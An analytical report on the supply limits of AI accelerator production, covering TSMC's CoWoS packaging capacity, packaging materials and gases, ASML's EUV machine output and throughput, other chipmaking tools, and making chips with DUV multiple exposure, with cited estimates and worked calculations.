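A maker that shut down a line with 100,000 wafer starts a month for a six-month conversion would lose 600,000 wafers, enough for about 3.5 gigawatts of Rubin systems. If the new process doubled the bits per wafer, the line would need another six months at full output to make up the loss. A maker with contracts to fulfil would therefore have good reason to introduce 3D DRAM in a new cleanroom before converting its older lines.

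## Packaging capacity and materials

Memory makers need years to add capacity, but TSMC's packaging capacity grew about fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. That growth relieved a severe shortage in the spring of 2025. By July 2026 packaging was limiting accelerator output again.

### How CoWoS works

TSMC starts with a silicon wafer that will become a set of interposers. It etches holes into the silicon, fills them with copper and adds fine wiring on top. Machines then place the logic dies and HBM stacks on the wafer and solder them to the wiring through microbumps, solder contacts a few hundredths of a millimetre apart. Rubin's eight HBM stacks alone have 16,384 data lines (8 × 2,048), far more than an ordinary circuit board could carry in the same space.

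Next, TSMC fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer until the copper shows, and cuts the wafer into pieces. Each piece goes onto a substrate, a small multilayer circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart to solder to the server's main board.

Blackwell uses a version called CoWoS-L, which replaces the single sheet of silicon with small silicon bridges set in resin. Its yields were low at first, but Epoch AI reports that a mask change had fixed the problem by late 2024. In May 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen 2026) reported yields above 98%, so further yield gains can add little output.

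### Why larger packages use more capacity

Engineers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle is the area of the largest single exposure, 858 mm². If each HBM stack measures 11 by 11 mm, as Epoch AI assumes, Rubin's main parts cover 3.1 reticles, before its smaller chips and the gaps between parts:

2 × 858 + 8 × 121 = 2,684 mm²

TSMC makes 5-reticle packages in volume and is developing 9- and 14-reticle versions, according to 张's transcript of the October call. The news site Focus Taiwan reports that the 14-reticle version will carry 20 HBM stacks and enter production in 2028.

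The table shows roughly how many square interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer in straight rows, with a 3 mm margin at the edge.

| Interposer area | Length of each side | Interposers per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reticles | 51 mm | 16 |
| 5 reticles | 66 mm | 12 |
| 9 reticles | 88 mm | 5 |
| 14 reticles | 110 mm | 2 or 3 |

A 14-reticle interposer has 2.8 times the area of a 5-reticle one, but at best a quarter as many fit on a wafer, because larger squares leave more of the round wafer unused. Computing power per wafer falls much less than the number of packages, because a 14-reticle package has room for about ten large logic dies beside its memory, while a 5-reticle package with eight memory stacks has room for about three. A packaging wafer would therefore hold 20 to 30 large dies instead of 36.

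TSMC plans to reduce the waste with CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers. A panel 500 mm square, for example, would have 3.5 times the area of a wafer and hold 16 of the largest packages. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) forecasts pilot production in mid-2027 and full-scale production in 2028 or 2029, starting with Nvidia's future Feynman platform.

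### How fast capacity has grown

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. The figures through 2025 are the analyst estimates that Epoch AI uses, and the later ones come from the trade press.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | about 130,000 |
| 2027 | 200,000 or more, reported target |

The midpoints give the growth over two years:

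70,000 ÷ 14,500 = 4.8

Given the ranges, the figure could be anywhere from 4.1 to 5.8. Growth in 2026 was about 86%, a lower rate than before but a larger increase in the number of wafers.

TSMC had planned CoWoS capacity of 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 but would exceed 130,000, according to a report from the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES reposted in Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) also gives 130,000, citing the Taiwanese outlet TechNews. Epoch AI uses a lower range of 90,000 to 110,000.

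Plans for 2027 are less certain. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes its figure to "market chatter". In April, TrendForce cited an estimate of 170,000, while Eastmoney reports hopes of 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027. AsiaAI.FYI gives 260,000 by 2028, which could mean the end of 2027 or the end of 2028.

In May 2026, TSMC forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce. At 80% a year, capacity would grow about 19-fold over the five years. If it reaches 200,000 wafers in 2027, it would have been about 10,600 in 2022, which fits Epoch AI's range for the end of 2023. This is only a rough check, because Focus Taiwan's account of the forecast also includes SoIC, TSMC's method of stacking dies.

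Past forecasts of CoWoS capacity were far too low. In May 2024, TSMC planned to expand capacity by 60% a year through 2026 (Shilov, 2024, *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*). From the 2023 midpoint, that would have produced about 59,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, a level TSMC passed a year early. As late as June 2025, DIGITIMES forecast 88,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026.

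### Why packaging could grow so quickly

The wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the wiring on a leading-edge chip, so packaging lines do not need EUV machines. Chen reports that packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives eight months. A line TSMC orders in January can therefore have its tools by autumn if a building is ready.

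TSMC also obtained buildings quickly. It bought a plant in Tainan from the display-panel maker Innolux and expected to have it in small-scale production by the end of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024). TSMC was expanding at three other sites in Taiwan at the same time. Builders began the Chiayi plant in May 2024 and had much of its steel frame up by December. Eastmoney's supply-chain sources say crews now work in shifts around the clock at nearly all of TSMC's new plants.

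Packaging is also cheaper to expand. In July 2026 TSMC said it would spend 10% to 20% of that year's $60–64 billion capital budget, or $6–13 billion, on packaging, testing, masks and other items combined. It would spend 70% to 80%, or $42–51 billion, on leading-edge and other advanced processes.

The shortage took well over a year to ease. TSMC announced in 2023 that it would more than double its CoWoS packaging capacity by the end of 2024, yet Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers still used 99% of the supply in the first quarter of 2025 and 83% in the second. By then there was spare capacity for the older kind of CoWoS, but supply of the kind that Nvidia's Blackwell chips need remained tight.

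### Why fabs cannot grow at the same speed

Between 2023 and 2025, TSMC added about 55,000 wafers a month of packaging capacity. A fivefold increase in N3 capacity from its end-of-2025 level would add about 520,000 wafers a month, equivalent to about 21 fabs that each start 25,000 wafers a month. At $20 billion per fab, these would cost $420 billion.

TSMC could not buy a display factory and quickly turn it into an N3 fab, because few buildings meet a fab's standards for vibration and dust. TSMC can order most of its packaging tools once it knows how many logic wafers it will have, but it has to commit to the fabs years earlier.

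### The shortage in 2026

Packaging became scarce again because demand kept growing. In June 2026 TrendForce cited investors who put the gap between supply and demand at about 20% and expected it to narrow to 10% by the end of the year. Wei confirmed the shortage in TSMC's July call, but the percentages are investors' estimates. In September Chen reported that CoWoS was still in short supply.

Packaging and memory now seem roughly balanced. If CoWoS capacity averaged 100,000 wafers a month in 2026, with 12 to 16 packages per wafer and a 98% yield, TSMC could package 14 to 19 million accelerators of about Rubin's size that year. The forecasts by Chiam and colleagues imply HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits, enough for 15 million Rubins.

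Higher packaging prices are unlikely to reduce demand much. Epoch AI puts the price of a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000, or about $1,400 per package with 12 packages to a wafer. The 20% increase that Tom's Hardware reports would add about $280 to the cost of an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

### Packaging by other firms

According to TrendForce, other packaging firms could add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which would bring the industry's total close to 200,000. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and large cloud companies are turning to Amkor and to UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that works on older nodes.

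Intel offers a different method, EMIB-T, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate, so it doesn't need a large interposer. Wei told analysts in July that he welcomed it. TSMC earns most of its money from wafers, so it gains when another firm packages chips that would otherwise wait. Wei did not sound worried that customers would move their wafer orders to Intel too, and pointed out that packaging firms such as ASE have not become rivals in making chips.

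These alternatives may help less with the largest accelerators. Wei said in October that he believed no other company was making 5-reticle packages in volume. He has a commercial interest in that claim. Even if he is wrong, a designer would have to adapt and requalify its package before switching from CoWoS to EMIB-T.

Test equipment may also limit output, because accelerators cannot ship faster than they can be tested. Wei said in July that testers were in short supply because some customers' products need more of them, and that TSMC had to spend more on test equipment.

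### Substrates, glass cloth and gases

The materials below have longer supply chains than packaging, and the evidence of shortages is weaker.

| Material | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity | Evidence of shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrates | several firms, mostly in Asia | up to about two years | trade reports, and Nvidia's decision to finance new capacity |
| Build-up film | Ajinomoto, with nearly the whole market | not public | none specific to the film |
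| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo, for the best grade | new shipments due in 2027 | trade estimates |
| Helium | a few gas-producing countries | usually years | a warning about gas prices in general |

#### Substrates and build-up film

A substrate has a stiff core of resin and glass cloth. Manufacturers add thin insulating layers to both sides and form copper wiring on each layer. The usual insulator is Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), named after the Japanese company that makes it. Larger interposers need larger substrates. If the substrate grows in proportion, a 14-reticle package needs 2.8 times the substrate area of a 5-reticle one. A single defect also ruins a larger, more expensive piece.

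Memory and AI firms are signing multi-year contracts for ABF substrates, according to Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power*. The article is a weak source because Borecraft used AI to help draft it from other trade reports. Nvidia's October 2026 financing agreement is better evidence because the company is committing its own money. The agreement's delivery dates, from 2027 through 2028, suggest a wait of up to about two years for new substrate capacity. The reports describe tight supplies of finished substrates, so they do not show that Ajinomoto is short of the film used to make them.

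#### Glass cloth

The glass in the core keeps the package flat. Ordinary glass cloth expands about twice as much as silicon when heated, and the difference can bend the package and crack its solder joints. T-glass, a low-expansion type, grows by about 2.8 parts per million for each degree Celsius (Borecraft prints "2.8%"). Over a length of 100 mm and a rise of 200 °C, T-glass lengthens by about 0.06 mm, ordinary glass by about 0.11 mm, and silicon by about 0.05 mm. The mismatch grows with the length of the package, so the largest accelerators need T-glass most.

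Borecraft reports that the Japanese firm Nittobo is effectively the only qualified supplier of the best grade of glass cloth. Nittobo's new capacity should start up at the end of 2026 and ship glass in 2027. Taiwanese substrate makers expected T-glass supply to fall 10% to 20% short in 2026, and a wider category of high-end glass cloth to fall more than 40% short in the second half. Borecraft got these estimates partly through a component distributor, which benefits when buyers fear a shortage. Substrate makers may also have ordered more than they need.

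A shortage of that size need not reduce accelerator output, because phone and memory packages use T-glass too. Suppose AI packages account for a third of demand, supply is 15% short, and AI firms outbid everyone else. AI firms would then get all the glass they want, and the other buyers would get about 22% less than they want. But with a single supplier, a fire or a failed furnace could do far more damage than the current shortage.

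#### Helium and other gases

Fabs use helium to cool wafers during etching and to find leaks in vacuum equipment. Producers separate helium from natural gas, mainly in the United States and Qatar, so new supply usually depends on gas projects that take years. Buyers cannot store liquid helium for long because it slowly boils away, but fabs can capture and reuse some of what they use.

A serious disruption to helium supplies would affect logic and memory fabs at the same time, but TSMC's results for the spring of 2026 show no sign of one. In April 2026, TSMC warned that the situation in the Middle East could raise the cost of certain chemicals and gases, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. TSMC said it was too early to quantify the effect on profits, and the summary does not mention helium. Three months later, TSMC reported that its gross margin had risen to 67.7% and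 said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans.

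## Lithography machines and other chipmaking tools

TSMC can expand only as fast as it gets machines, and the hardest to get are ASML's EUV lithography machines. In July 2026 ASML thought its planned output for 2027 would roughly match demand. By October it expected to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Patel had predicted in March that EUV machines would become the biggest limit on AI chip production by 2028 or 2029.

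### How an EUV machine works

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The most advanced DUV machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while EUV machines use 13.5. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. The machine works in four steps:

1. A generator releases droplets of molten tin, and a laser fires at them 50,000 times a second, according to Kearl, in *Scarcity of the EUV Lithography Machine, Infinite Demand*. Patel describes three hits per droplet. The first two spread the tin out, and the third heats it until it gives off EUV light.
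2. Mirrors collect the light and direct it onto the mask, which is itself a patterned mirror.
3. More mirrors shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer.
4. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions while the light scans one section of the wafer, called a field. The wafer then shifts to the next field, and the machine repeats the scan dozens of times to cover the whole wafer.

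An EUV pass is one exposure of a whole wafer. Between passes, the wafer goes through dozens of other steps elsewhere in the fab, and the next pass has to line up with the earlier ones to within about 3 nanometres. Patel points out that small errors in different parts of the machine add up, so most parts have to be accurate to less than one nanometre. The stages that carry the mask and the wafer have to be this accurate while accelerating at about 9 g.

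Each mirror in an EUV lithography machine absorbs about 30% of the light that reaches it, so less than 3% remains after ten reflections. This is why the power of the light source strongly affects how many wafers a machine can expose in an hour.

### Why only ASML makes them

The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon make older kinds of lithography machine, but neither sells EUV machines. ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s. Patel says the company then took five to seven years to make the machines accurate and reliable enough for mass production, which began in earnest around 2020. A new competitor would have to solve the same problems and build a similar network of suppliers.

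The supplier network is the main reason output of EUV machines rises slowly. Each machine has four main parts. Cymer, a company ASML owns, makes the light source in San Diego. The mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. Patel estimates that more than 10,000 suppliers contribute, counting the suppliers' own suppliers.

The German company Zeiss makes the most important optics. Patel thinks each machine has about 18 mirrors, each with many extremely thin layers. A flaw in one layer or a slight error in the curve can ruin a mirror. At 18 mirrors per machine, making 65 machines a year takes 1,170 mirrors, and making 110 takes 1,980. That is a lot for a small group of specialists to make, though too few for a mass-production line. Patel guesses that Zeiss has fewer than 1,000 people on this work, and new staff need long training.

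ASML builds and tests each lithography machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships it, and then reassembles and retests it at the customer's fab. Patel says this takes many months. A machine that leaves the factory in December therefore adds nothing to that year's chip output.

Suppliers, who have lived through several booms and busts, have also been cautious. Patel says that each company in the chain tends to plan for somewhat less than its customer asks for. If four companies in a row each plan for 10% less than the one before, the last one prepares for only 66% of the original demand.

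### ASML's output and plans

ASML's standard EUV machines are "low-NA" models, where NA is numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. ASML (2026) announced in July that it had capacity for about 65 low-NA machines in 2026, would add 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. In *ASML Holding NV*, a transcript of the company's October results interview, chief executive Christophe Fouquet says that 65 is more than 50% above the previous year, so ASML shipped at most 43 in 2025.

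The table compares these plans with Patel's forecast from March. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* gives the same unit numbers for 2027 and 2028.

| Year | Patel's forecast | ASML's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 70 | about 65 |
| 2027 | about 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | – | about 110, not yet firm |
| 2030 | a little over 100 | not announced |

Patel thought ASML could make at most 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even if it expanded very aggressively. ASML now hopes to pass that number in 2028. In Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript of the July call, Fouquet says that both 30% increases would come from better use of existing space, without new cleanrooms.

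Patel's ceiling therefore looks too low, although ASML has yet to deliver either increase. Fouquet said in October that ASML was looking for ways to go further and add more than 30% in 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that construction of a second large campus in Eindhoven began on 8 September. ASML will still need to move equipment and trained staff into the campus, so it will probably help more after 2028 than before.

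At the peak of the Covid boom, ASML could meet only about half of demand, according to *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026). It responded by planning extra capacity that it could activate later, and it is now using those plans. In April 2026, Fouquet told shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the bottleneck "by all possible means". A month later, he told Reuters reporter Sterling that supply would limit the chip market "for quite a while".

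By July 2026 ASML had orders for nearly all the low-NA EUV machines it planned to make in 2027, so a customer who ordered then would probably wait at least a year and a half. Some customers now want to order for 2029 and 2030. On the sample schedule for a greenfield fab, a firm that approves a fab in December 2026 would need its first EUV machines in early 2029 and should order them immediately.

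### Price

Patel estimates that an EUV machine costs $300–400 million. (Kearl's "multi-billion-dollar" price seems too high, since ASML's EUV sales totaled only €3.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026.) Patel also estimates that the machines needed to supply one gigawatt of AI chips a year cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished gigawatt costs about $50 billion. The machines last ten years or more, and if they supplied one gigawatt a year for ten years, they would add $120 million to the cost of each gigawatt, or about 0.2%.

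ASML could therefore charge much more without losing many orders from AI chipmakers. Patel says it has never raised prices by more than its machines improved. This may be changing, as ASML will raise prices from 2027, with the full effect in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*. Higher prices would let ASML pay its suppliers to expand before the suppliers are certain of demand, though this will not produce more mirrors in the short run.

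### How many machines one gigawatt needs

Patel's estimate starts with the wafers in one gigawatt of Rubin systems, about 55,000 on N3, 6,000 on N5 and 170,000 of DRAM. Each N3 wafer needs about 20 EUV passes:

55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes

He rounds the total for all three types of wafer to 2 million passes and does not break down the other 0.9 million. If an N5 wafer needs about 14 passes, N5 wafers account for only 84,000 of those. That leaves about 816,000 for memory, or nearly five per DRAM wafer.

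Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = about 590,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 = 3.4 machines

He rounds this up to 3.5 machines for each gigawatt a year. He then estimates how many machines will exist in 2030. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 at the start of 2026. Adding 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more each year up to 100 in 2030 gives about 700:

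700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year

This is what the machines could support if all of them were used only for AI chips, which Patel does not expect. He uses the figure to judge individual companies' plans. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year, which would take about a quarter of the total.

Two corrections to Patel's figure of 700 machines roughly cancel out. If ASML makes 65, 85 and 110 machines in 2026, 2027 and 2028 and then stays at 110 a year, the total will be about 755 at the end of 2030. But many of the 110 machines made in 2030 will spend much of that year in crates or in testing, and leaving out all 110 gives about 645. Even if ASML's output kept growing by 30% a year through 2030, the total would be about 860, only 23% above Patel's figure, because most of the machines in use in 2030 will have been made in earlier years.

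The number of passes per gigawatt will also change. Fouquet said in July that DRAM makers are replacing groups of DUV exposures with single EUV exposures. If a DRAM wafer needed seven passes instead of five, one gigawatt of Rubin systems would need about 2.3 million passes, and the same machines would support 15% fewer gigawatts.

### How fast the machines really work

Zuhair reports in *ASML Set to Boost Chip Output 50% by 2030* that ASML rates its current machines at 220 wafers an hour with a 600-watt light source, almost three times Patel's figure of 75. At 220 wafers an hour, one machine would make 1.7 million passes a year, and a gigawatt would need only 1.2 machines.

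Patel does not explain his lower figure, but part of the gap probably comes from the dose, the light energy that each square centimetre of photoresist receives. ASML states its speeds for a dose of 30 millijoules, and many layers need more. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a DUV photon, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. As a result, the number that land on a tiny feature varies by chance, and some features print badly. A higher dose reduces this problem but lengthens each exposure.

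ASML's own numbers allow a rough estimate of the effect. The company expects a 1,000-watt source to raise the rating from 220 to 330 wafers an hour, which means 10.9 seconds per wafer instead of 16.4. Suppose that exposure time falls in proportion to power, and that moving and measuring the wafer takes a fixed time. The two ratings then imply 13.6 seconds of exposure at 600 watts and 2.7 seconds for everything else:

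Seconds per wafer = 2.7 + 13.6 × (dose ÷ 30) × (600 ÷ watts)

At twice the rated dose, a 600-watt machine would expose about 120 wafers an hour. Its output would fall to 75 wafers an hour only at a dose of about 100 millijoules per square centimeter, which is probably more than most layers need.

Daily operation can explain much of the remaining shortfall. A working machine may still have to wait for wafers, change masks or run test wafers. If it spent 80% of its uptime on product wafers, its output would fall from 120 an hour to 96. Many machines in use are also older and slower than the current model, which lowers the average further.

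TSMC's output suggests that the true average is much closer to Patel's figure than to ASML's rating. At the end of 2025, TSMC was making N3 wafers at a rate of about 1.6 million a year and N5 wafers at about 1.8 million:

1.6 million × 20 + 1.8 million × 14 = 57 million passes

A rate of 75 wafers an hour is more plausible than 220. This work would take 97 machines at the lower rate but only 33 at the higher one, which would leave more than 200 others for memory, research, the first N2 wafers and TSMC's much smaller competitors. Chipmakers would be unlikely to queue for new machines if they had that much spare capacity. The check is rough because chipmakers do not publish how many EUV machines they use for each purpose.

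By 2030, though, an average of 75 wafers an hour will probably be too low. About 430 of Patel's 700 machines will have arrived in 2026 or later. If these expose 120 wafers an hour and the older ones 75, the average is about 100. Patel acknowledges he ignored such improvements to keep the calculation simple.

The table shows how many gigawatts 700 machines could support in 2030, depending on their speed and the share of EUV passes that goes to AI.

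| Wafers per hour | Machines per gigawatt | All passes for AI | 60% for AI | 30% for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (Patel) | 3.4 | 210 | 120 | 60 |
| 100 (mixed fleet) | 2.5 | 280 | 170 | 80 |
| 220 (current rating) | 1.2 | 610 | 360 | 180 |
| 330 (1,000-watt rating) | 0.8 | 910 | 550 | 270 |

The largest numbers are not forecasts. At $50 billion per gigawatt, even 200 gigawatts a year would cost $10 trillion, whereas Patel estimates 2026 spending across the whole AI supply chain at around $1 trillion.

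### Stronger light sources and upgrades

A 1,000-watt source would increase throughput in a real fab by more than the 50% rise in ASML's rating. At higher doses, exposure takes up more of the total time, so extra light saves more time. By the formula above, a machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour because of a very high dose would reach about 120, a gain of 60%.

The effect by 2030 depends on how many machines get the new source. ASML has shown that the source can run at 1,000 watts under the conditions a customer would require, but has not said when fabs will have it. Zuhair expects it to suit the current model and newer ones rather than the oldest machines, and notes that it needs more electricity, cooling and hydrogen. If 300 of 700 machines had the source by 2030 and each produced 60% more, total output would rise by about 26%. Patel's figure of 200 gigawatts would then rise to roughly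 250.

Smaller improvements are arriving sooner. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in July that the 30% increase in machines for 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments, because the models ASML sells will be faster on average. That works out to about 12% more capacity per machine.

ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs. In a video interview about the July results, ASML (2026) explained that many of these are software, so the customer gets more wafers immediately and loses little production time. A 10% improvement across the roughly 340 machines in existence at the end of 2026 would add as much capacity as 34 new ones, about half a year of ASML's production. Revenue from service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter, more than ASML had forecast.

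High-NA EUV machines, which can print finer details in one exposure, will probably matter less for AI chip production this decade. Intel has begun to use them for some of its laptop processors, but an analyst on the July call noted that TSMC considers them too expensive. The machines also print a field only half as large as standard EUV machines do, so a die of Rubin's size would need two exposures joined together, or the designer would have to split it into smaller dies.

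### Why Enverus forecasts so much less

The energy research firm Enverus also bases its forecast on EUV machines, yet it expects only 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. Its main assumptions, given in *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026), are that AI took 20% to 25% of the world's EUV passes in 2025 and will take about 30% in 2030, and that most of the growth will come from new machines rather than from capacity that now serves other products.

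The difference in AI's share explains much of the gap. Patel's 200 gigawatts would use every machine, and 30% of that is 60 gigawatts. This is still 2.4 times as much as Enverus expects. If Enverus also assumed 700 machines, AI would have 210 of them, and each gigawatt would need 8.4 machines instead of 3.5:

210 ÷ 25 = 8.4

Enverus may have based its calculation on older accelerators. A Blackwell draws about half as much power as a Rubin, though both have two large logic dies, so a gigawatt of Blackwells contains 1.6 to 2.3 times as many dies as a gigawatt of Rubins. But Blackwell's N5 wafers need about 14 passes instead of 20, so the number of logic passes would be only about 1.2 to 1.6 times as high. Enverus may also expect something other than lithography to limit production. It names packaging as the main near-term limit, and Patel's figure does not account for packaging.

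Kearl, who wrote the Enverus study, argues that makers of phones, cars and consumer electronics have already claimed the existing EUV capacity. But those customers are losing wafers on N3, so their claim is not a good reason to assume that AI's share will stay stable. The share that Chiam and colleagues forecast for AI in 2027 would amount to about 2.1 million wafers that year, enough for 38 gigawatts at 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. That is already more than the top of Enverus's range for 2030.

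Shortages of memory or packaging could keep some of those wafers from becoming finished accelerators in 2027. If all of them did become accelerators, AI would need about 130 EUV machines at Patel's figure for machine speed, or about a third of the roughly 380 in use by mid-2027. Enverus does not expect AI to reach that share even by 2030, so its forecast looks too low unless AI spending falls sharply.

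A 60% share seems more plausible for 2030 than 30% or 100%. At an average of 100 wafers an hour, it would allow about 170 gigawatts. That estimate could be wrong by half in either direction, because the share, the dose and the number of passes are all uncertain.

### EUV machines for new fabs

The number of fabs ASML can equip depends on how many EUV machines each one needs. A fab with 25,000 N3 wafer starts a month needs 6 million EUV passes a year, which takes about ten machines at Patel's speed, or six or seven new ones at 120 wafers an hour. These machines are a tiny fraction of the 2,000 or so tools in a large fab, but together they can cost $2–4 billion.

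If ASML makes 110 EUV machines in 2028, it could equip 11 to 17 fabs of this size. But memory makers need EUV machines too. Logic and memory each accounted for about half of ASML's machine sales in the second quarter of 2026, and sales to memory makers are growing three times as fast as sales to logic makers. If the EUV machines were split evenly, logic makers would have enough for five to nine such fabs a year, and those fabs would have to make chips for phones and PCs as well as AI.

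One very large project could use up more than two years of ASML's planned EUV output. Elon Musk plans a chip plant called Terafab for his companies, and Patel says Musk wants to make a million wafers a month. If each wafer needed 20 EUV passes and each machine handled 120 wafers an hour, the plant would need about 250 new EUV machines. ASML plans to make about 195 in 2027 and 2028 combined. Fouquet told Sterling that Terafab would stretch toolmakers' capacity, but that Musk was "very serious" about it.

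Chipmakers need cleanroom space to install EUV machines. In 2026 and 2027, the shortage of that space at TSMC and the memory makers may limit output more than ASML's supply of machines does. Once the fabs now under construction are ready, the supply of EUV machines is more likely to be the main limit.

### Etch, deposition and inspection tools

Most of the steps between EUV passes use machines from other companies:

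| Type of tool | What it does | Main makers |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | adds thin films of material | Applied Materials, Lam Research |
| Etch | removes material that the photoresist does not protect | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Coating and cleaning | applies photoresist and washes wafers | Tokyo Electron |
| Inspection and measurement | finds defects and checks dimensions | KLA, ASML |
| DUV lithography | prints the less demanding layers | ASML, Nikon, Canon |

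Tools other than lithography machines account for most spending on chipmaking equipment. Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investment newsletter, reports SEMI's forecast that chipmakers will buy $143.9 billion of wafer-processing equipment in 2026. If services and upgrades keep their present share of revenue at ASML, which makes lithography machines, the company's machine sales will be about €32 billion, or $35 billion. Other firms would supply about three-quarters of the total.

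Toolmakers do not usually publish their lead times. Etch, deposition and inspection tools typically take six months to a year to arrive after being ordered, but some customers waited up to 18 months during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022. Waits may lengthen again. SEMI expects total equipment sales, including tools for testing and packaging, to grow by more than 23% in 2026, and newer chips need more etching, deposition and inspection per wafer.

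These tools should still be easier to scale than EUV machines. Most are smaller and simpler, and for many steps a chipmaker can choose between two or more suppliers. Switching takes time because engineers have to qualify the new tool and adjust the process around it. Chipmakers have less choice in inspection equipment, because KLA dominates several types.

DUV machines are also in demand, because they print most of the layers even in an N3 chip. The most advanced DUV models are immersion machines, which print through a thin layer of water to sharpen the image. ASML will ship about 130 of them in 2026, roughly as many as in 2025. It plans to make about 170 in 2027 and is considering 220 in 2028, the same percentage increases as for EUV.

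## Making AI chips without EUV machines

Chipmakers can make fairly advanced chips with DUV machines alone if they expose some layers several times. TSMC launched its 7 nm node, N7, in 2018 without EUV machines and used it for the A100, Nvidia's main AI accelerator from 2020. Chinese firms cannot buy EUV machines, so they now make accelerators the same way.

### How multiple exposure works

The pitch of a pattern is the distance from one line to the next. The smallest pitch that a machine can print in one exposure depends on its wavelength and its numerical aperture (NA):

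Smallest pitch = wavelength ÷ (2 × NA)

An immersion DUV machine uses 193 nm light and has a numerical aperture (NA) of 1.35, which limits a single exposure to a pitch of at least 71 nm. In production, chipmakers stay closer to 80 nm. The finest wires on N7 have a pitch of 40 nm, so a single DUV exposure cannot print them. The limit for a low-NA EUV machine is about 20 nm.

Chipmakers have two main ways to halve the pitch with DUV:

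- They divide the lines between two masks. The fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps.
- They print lines at a pitch of 80 nm, coat the sides of each line with a thin film, and remove the line itself. Each line leaves two thin walls, so the pitch falls to 40 nm. Further exposures cut the walls to length.

Repeating these steps gives even finer patterns, but alignment errors add up. If two masks pattern the same layer and the second is misaligned by a few nanometres, neighbouring wires can touch and ruin the chip.

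The cost in steps is easiest to see with N5, which needs about 14 EUV passes per wafer. If a chipmaker replaced each pass with three DUV exposures, the wafer would need 28 more exposures, most with their own coating, etching, cleaning and measurement. At one day per exposure, a common rule of thumb, the wafer would spend four more weeks in the fab. If each added exposure spoiled 0.5% of the chips, the fab would lose 13% of them:

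1 − 0.995²⁸ = 0.13

The exposures are fast. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) lists ASML's best immersion DUV machines at 330 wafers an hour. With three exposures per layer, that falls to 110 wafers an hour, half the rating of a current EUV machine. DUV machines are much cheaper, so most of the extra cost of working without EUV probably comes from the additional etching and the lost chips.

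Public figures for the total cost are poor. SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, a forum copy of a press report, cites industry sources who expected SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to reach a 5 nm yield of about 30% and charge 50% more than TSMC. If TSMC's yield were 60%, a working die from SMIC would cost three times as much:

1.5 × 60 ÷ 30 = 3

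### The case for older fabs

Patel's interviewer suggested that the rest of the world could also return to this method. If EUV machines limit output, AI firms could order chips from 7 nm fabs, which don't need them. He guessed that N7 capacity is similar to N3 capacity, at around 150,000 wafers a month, and might supply another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

He argued that smaller transistors account for little of Nvidia's progress. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. He put the Blackwell-generation B100 at a little over 1,000 trillion, only about three times as many. Some of that gain came from better design.

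Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 version of Blackwell support him. It performs 10,000 trillion operations per second with four-bit numbers, 32 times the A100's 16-bit figure. The gain breaks down roughly as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Two large dies instead of one | 2 |
| Four-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 4 |
| Smaller transistors, higher power and better design | 4 |

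An A100 has 54 billion transistors and each Blackwell die has 104 billion. Smaller transistors therefore directly account for about a factor of two in the performance gap, and a new 7 nm design could close much of the rest.

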